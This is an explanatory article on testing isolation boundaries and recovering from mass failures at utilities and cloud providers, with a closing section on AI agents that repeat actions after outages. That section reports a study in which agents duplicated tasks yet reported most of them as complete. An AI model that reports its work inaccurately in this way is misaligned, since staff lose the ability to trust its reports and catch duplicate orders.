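The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has promoted this approach for more than a decade. Its engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out how the plant delivers them and redesign it so that no digital command can cause the worst failures. Steffenson, who manages related research at the laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI strengthens the case because it helps attackers find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. He also argues that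 a one-time redesign increasingly compares well with the rising cost of digital defence. He gives no figures, so an operator would have to work out the cost for its own plant.

Physical limits need maintenance, and staff cannot relax them quickly in an emergency. These limits are also better at preventing a dangerous action than at reversing a needless shutdown. A relief valve can keep a water main from bursting, but if automation wrongly stops the pumps, someone has to be able to restart them by hand.

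## Testing the boundaries and recovering from a failure

Google had separate regions in June 2025, and Microsoft had divided its email gateway into thousands of units by November 2026, but in both outages the failure spread across the divisions. An operator can find such weaknesses earlier by testing its boundaries, starting with tests that take almost no effort and working up to ones that resemble a real failure. The example is again the utility with 3,000 substations, divided into north and south.

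### Permissions on paper, then a forbidden command

Engineers can begin by tracing permissions on paper, working upwards from single machines as they did for the inventory. The utility passes if no authority exceeds its ceiling and no route leads from a northern account to a southern machine. In its isolation guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate lists services that often turn out to be shared: logins, network addresses, certificates, clocks, backups, storage and the physical servers that run programs for both sides. It also wants operators to record the owner and purpose of every connection, so staff know what will stop if they cut it.

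A diagram shows only the dependencies that somebody knew about. In October 2026 one of Google's London zones went offline. A zone is a group of data centres within a larger region. According to Google Cloud, control systems that served the whole region were still calling components in the offline zone. The calls timed out, which stalled new jobs elsewhere in the region.

Next, an engineer tests the boundary by using the northern orchestrator's credentials to order the isolation of a spare computer in the south. The southern systems should reject the order, log it and alert staff there. The engineer then sends the same order to a spare computer in the north, where it should work. If it fails there too, the rejection in the south may only mean that the command was badly written. The engineer repeats the test with the update server's credentials, a help-desk account, a supplier's account and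 the emergency account.

A firewall that blocks a connection one day may allow it the next if someone changes a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends automatic tests of whether critical and non-critical networks can reach each other, in both directions, with an alert if they can. But these tests cover only the routes that engineers thought of, and an intruder who can rewrite the firewall's rules can open new ones.

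### A marked update

The utility can test the update channel by releasing a harmless file with a unique marker, such as a policy with one extra comment line, to the northern canaries. Staff then search every machine and database for the marker, which should appear only on the canaries until someone approves the next stage. At Google Cloud, a marked policy would have appeared in every region within seconds. The utility needs a marked file for each kind of update, because a company may stage one kind and not another, as CrowdStrike did when it staged its software but not its detection rules.

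The same exercise can show how long it takes to halt a release. Partway through, the organisers raise a false alarm and count how many substations install the file afterwards. If the release reaches 50 substations a minute and the halt takes six minutes, another 300 will install it. The organisers should time the halt from the alarm, because deciding to halt a release can take longer than halting it. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers took 47 minutes to stop new copies of the bad file after they were confident it was the trigger.

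The marked file does no harm, so the test shows where a bad file would go but not whether anyone would notice it. Engineers can test detection separately by making a few canaries report false crashes.

### Cutting a region off

In the third kind of test, the utility disconnects the south from everything outside it. The south passes if its staff can still log in, change settings, renew credentials and supply critical customers at a level agreed in advance, for example in megawatts.

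The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes a graduated plan for a fictitious electricity company. The company first blocks remote access by staff outside its premises, then remote access from inside them. Next it cuts all connections between office systems and OT, then the less important links to other OT networks, and finally everything else. A utility could rehearse the steps in this order and repair whatever breaks before going further. Eventually it has to isolate all its vital systems together, because testing only some may miss dependencies. "Until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know," said Matthew Rogers, an industrial control specialist at CISA, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

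A weekend of isolation is weak evidence that the south could last the three months that Australia sets as a target. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate explained the length of the target by saying that an operator might do without its billing system for a week or two, but not for three months without consequences. Engineers can find some of the problems that take longer to appear by listing everything that runs out, such as certificates, software licences, fuel and water-treatment chemicals, and by setting the clocks forward on a test network. Rare load conditions are harder to reproduce, so a successful test on a mild Sunday in May does not show that a region could run alone on the coldest evening in January.

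Many operators do not know how long they could run their plants by hand. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Every security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the whole office network; 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. But of 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they could partly do so, and 40% did not know.

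The two groups answered different questions, and a plant whose own control system still works would not need to run by hand. The sample of chiefs was also smaller. Still, only 14% of the chiefs reported routine technical testing, so few can have based their confidence on it. Their exercises also often leave out the people who would operate the plant by hand. IT security staff have to attend 83% of the exercises, but plant managers and frontline operators have to attend only 58%.

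Among organisations that test at least once a year and have fully built cyber resilience into their recovery plans, 46% said they could restart their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and the gap may exist because well-run organisations test more.

### Rehearsing a wrong mass action

The most realistic test is to make the automation do the wrong thing. Engineers first send the orchestrator false detections for every machine in a region, but replace the isolation command with one that only writes to a log. If the cap is 2% an hour and the region has 5,000 machines, the log should show 100 isolations and then only refusals, and an alarm should sound well before the hundredth isolation.

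The engineers can then isolate a few dozen real office computers during working hours. The users know about the test in advance, but the responders don't know when it will happen. The responders pass if they notice the isolations, stop the automation and release the computers without using any tool that a real mass isolation would have disabled. The test doesn't reproduce the load of a real event, and a login service that copes with 40 returning computers may not cope with 4,000.

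Nobody should test these boundaries on working breakers or turbines, so staff need realistic copies. For NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise, the SANS Institute prepared a working power-generation system with close to 70 physical control devices for 16 teams to defend, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. A mistake in the exercise can slow a turbine or open a breaker. Such an exercise is good training, but it can't show whether the boundaries in a team's own plant hold.

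### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who cannot run these tests can ask for their results. The answers below are invented.

| Evidence | A convincing answer | An empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reach of any one credential | "1,500 substations, through the southern root keys. We checked this against the machines' own records in October." | "We give everyone the least access they need." |
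| Time to halt a release | "Six minutes from the alarm. In that time 300 more substations installed the file." | "We can stop a release at any time." |
| Share of changes that skipped a stage | "Seven of 412 last quarter. Here are the reasons." | "All changes follow our process." |
| Last isolation test | "The south, on 3 October, for nine hours. Two systems failed and we have repaired one." | "Our regions are designed to run independently." |
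| Last use of emergency access | "In June. Four of 30 people could not log in." | "The passwords are in the safe." |
| Time to restore a region after a mass isolation | "Five hours for 200 machines. We have not tried more." | "We have backups." |

Convincing answers include a measurement and often an acknowledged problem. An operator that reports years of tests without a single failure has probably been testing too gently. Taking part in an exercise is also weak evidence that an operator can recover. GridEx, a North American exercise in which power companies respond to a simulated attack, drew more than 370 organisations in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. That figure doesn't show how many could have restored power.

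AWS says it designed its European Sovereign Cloud to keep running indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Independent auditors have examined the service's controls, but their first reports, known as Type 1, assess whether those controls were suitably designed and implemented. When Amazon presented the service in early 2026, customers had been using it for about six weeks, and nobody had yet tested it with its American connections cut. In heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*, Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said, "We have to test this now."

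The BSI has since published criteria for operating after such a disconnection, including a documented process. In heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, a BSI representative doubted that such clouds could run completely decoupled "for years to come", which is hard to reconcile with "indefinitely". An assessor should ask AWS for the date, length and results of a disconnection test.

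### Getting in when the usual tools have failed

Once a wrong action has spread, responders need to log in, see what is happening and send corrections, but all three may depend on the system that failed. In October 2025, Amazon's engineers found the source of the database failure after 50 minutes, but AWS reports that they then had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue.

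Cloudflare's access controls hampered repairs in both of its 2025 outages. The company then reviewed which tools engineers need to observe the network, find faults and make changes. It built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised with them first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff joined an engineering-wide drill. Cloudflare also set up a team to keep customers informed during major incidents, so that responders don't have to.

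The drill is better evidence than the 18 routes alone because it shows that many people have tried them. Cloudflare's account leaves out how long access took and which routes failed, and an assessor would want to know both.

The utility's emergency kit could include accounts that don't use the normal login service and a few laptops outside the device-management system. An attack like the one on Stryker would erase any laptop that system manages. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a secure paper copy of the isolation plan. Responders also need a separate way to talk to one another. In the 2021 GridEx exercise, participants found strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. Rogers suggests starting small, by testing whether employees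 can reach each other by backup methods.

Expertise can also be a shared dependency. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. A good drill therefore leaves out the most experienced engineer.

The inventory should list each emergency account, along with the break-glass route. Using one of these accounts should set off an alarm, and staff should change its password after every drill.

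### Returning machines in groups

Engineers have to remove whatever caused the failure before they bring any machine back into service, or the machines will read the same bad policy again. They should also stop the automation from acting on its detections for a while, because thousands of computers logging in at once can look like an attack.

Bringing every machine back at once can then cause a second outage. Suppose 1,500 southern computers all need new credentials from a service that handles ten requests a second in order of arrival. Each computer times out after 60 seconds and sends a new request, but its old request stays in the queue. In the first minute the service answers 600 computers, and the other 900 time out and send new requests. The service spends the next 90 seconds answering their old requests, which no computer is still waiting for, and by then the new ones have timed out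 too. Every minute 900 more requests arrive and the service handles only 600, so the queue keeps growing and no other computer gets credentials.

If staff instead reconnect 500 computers a minute, each group finishes in 50 seconds and all 1,500 are back within three minutes.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a failure of this kind in October 2025. The system that manages its physical servers needs a current "lease" on a server before it can start new work there. Many leases expired while the database was down. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, the system tried to renew them all, but the queue was so long that attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected machines to clear their queues. By 5:28 the system had renewed every lease. A backlog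 then formed in the system that sets up network connections for new servers, which did not return to normal until 10:36. AWS has promised tests for the lease recovery process.

A *metastable* failure is one that continues after its trigger has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations. The failures lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours, and repeated requests helped sustain more than half of them.

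Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, reproduced the problem in a simulation. A server could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30, and clients repeated any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one its backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. Making clients wait longer before each repeat prevented the failure. The paper favours having the server answer original requests before repeats, because this avoids the extra waiting.

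An operator often can't change its suppliers' software in this way, but it can control the order and size of the groups. Login, address and time services come first, because everything else needs them. One test site follows, then the sites where an outage does the most harm. Staff should set the group size by measuring the slowest shared service, and start the next group only when that service's queue is nearly empty. They should also lift the limits gradually. Amazon took almost two and a half hours to relax its limits. In November 2026, waiting traffic overwhelmed some of Microsoft's returning servers.

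### Agents that resume unfinished work

After an outage, AI agents may resume tasks that someone has already completed. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital's AI purchasing agent orders medical supplies just before its connection fails. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. A staff member phones and learns that the boxes are already on a truck, but when the connection returns, the agent's records still show the order as unconfirmed. Ordering again could bring a second shipment, while stopping all orders could delay supplies that the hospital urgently needs.

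In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how often agents repeat actions in this way. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, carried out tasks such as billing customers and deploying software on six simulated services. The test system injected faults and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. In some runs, every service that could create a duplicate accepted a unique task number and ignored repeats of any task it had already carried out under that number. The table gives the results for the four models that Li tested both ways.

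| What happened to the first request | Duplicates with the services' usual rules | Duplicates when unique numbers were available |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the confirmation was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It was delayed and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The strongest models almost never repeated an action when only the confirmation was lost, because they checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. Checking fails when the original request is still on its way, because the agent finds nothing and sends another request, and both take effect. Li proves that checking cannot reliably prevent this unless there is a known limit on the delay. When delays varied widely, even waiting up to an hour before checking left duplicates in 16% of runs.

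Agents caused fewer duplicates on services that gave them no way to check, because they usually asked a person instead. Software that automatically repeated failed requests for the agent cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

When an agent repeated a delayed request under its original number, the service never acted twice. Most of the remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a number, and in two cases the agent made up a new number for the repeat. The gateway that holds the credentials should therefore assign the number and keep it fixed. Li's services were simulated and none controlled a pump or a breaker, so the percentages may not carry over to OT. However, a delayed message can mislead an agent there in the same way.

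In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so staff can't rely on its report to find out what happened. They have to reconcile its list of unfinished tasks with records at the other end, such as the supplier's order book or the substation's event log.

Giving each order a unique number keeps it from being carried out twice, but not from being carried out too late. An instruction to reconnect a power line, sent before an outage, could take effect while a crew is repairing the line. Orders to physical equipment therefore need an expiry time. It also helps if an order states the desired result, because "set output to 90 megawatts" is harmless if it arrives twice, while a repeated "lower output by 10 megawatts" could cut output by 20.

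After an outage, the utility can at first let agents read records and prepare work but not carry it out. The gateway then releases routine tasks that reconciliation has shown to be unfinished. A person releases any task that would spend a lot of money, affect many machines or move physical equipment, after checking that the original approval still applies. The switch that restricts the agents must not depend on the login service that has just failed.

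The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, took a similar approach after the Microsoft outage of November 2026, though no AI agents were involved. It kept its online payments and applications closed over the weekend while Microsoft's services were returning, then reopened them one at a time after checks. Residents could still pay at the counter.

Eurasia Review also proposes a test buyers can set before signing a contract. The vendor simulates an order that the supplier accepts without confirming, an employee verifies it through another channel, and the agent then reconnects. The product passes if the next shift can work out what happened and the hospital ends up with exactly one authorised order.
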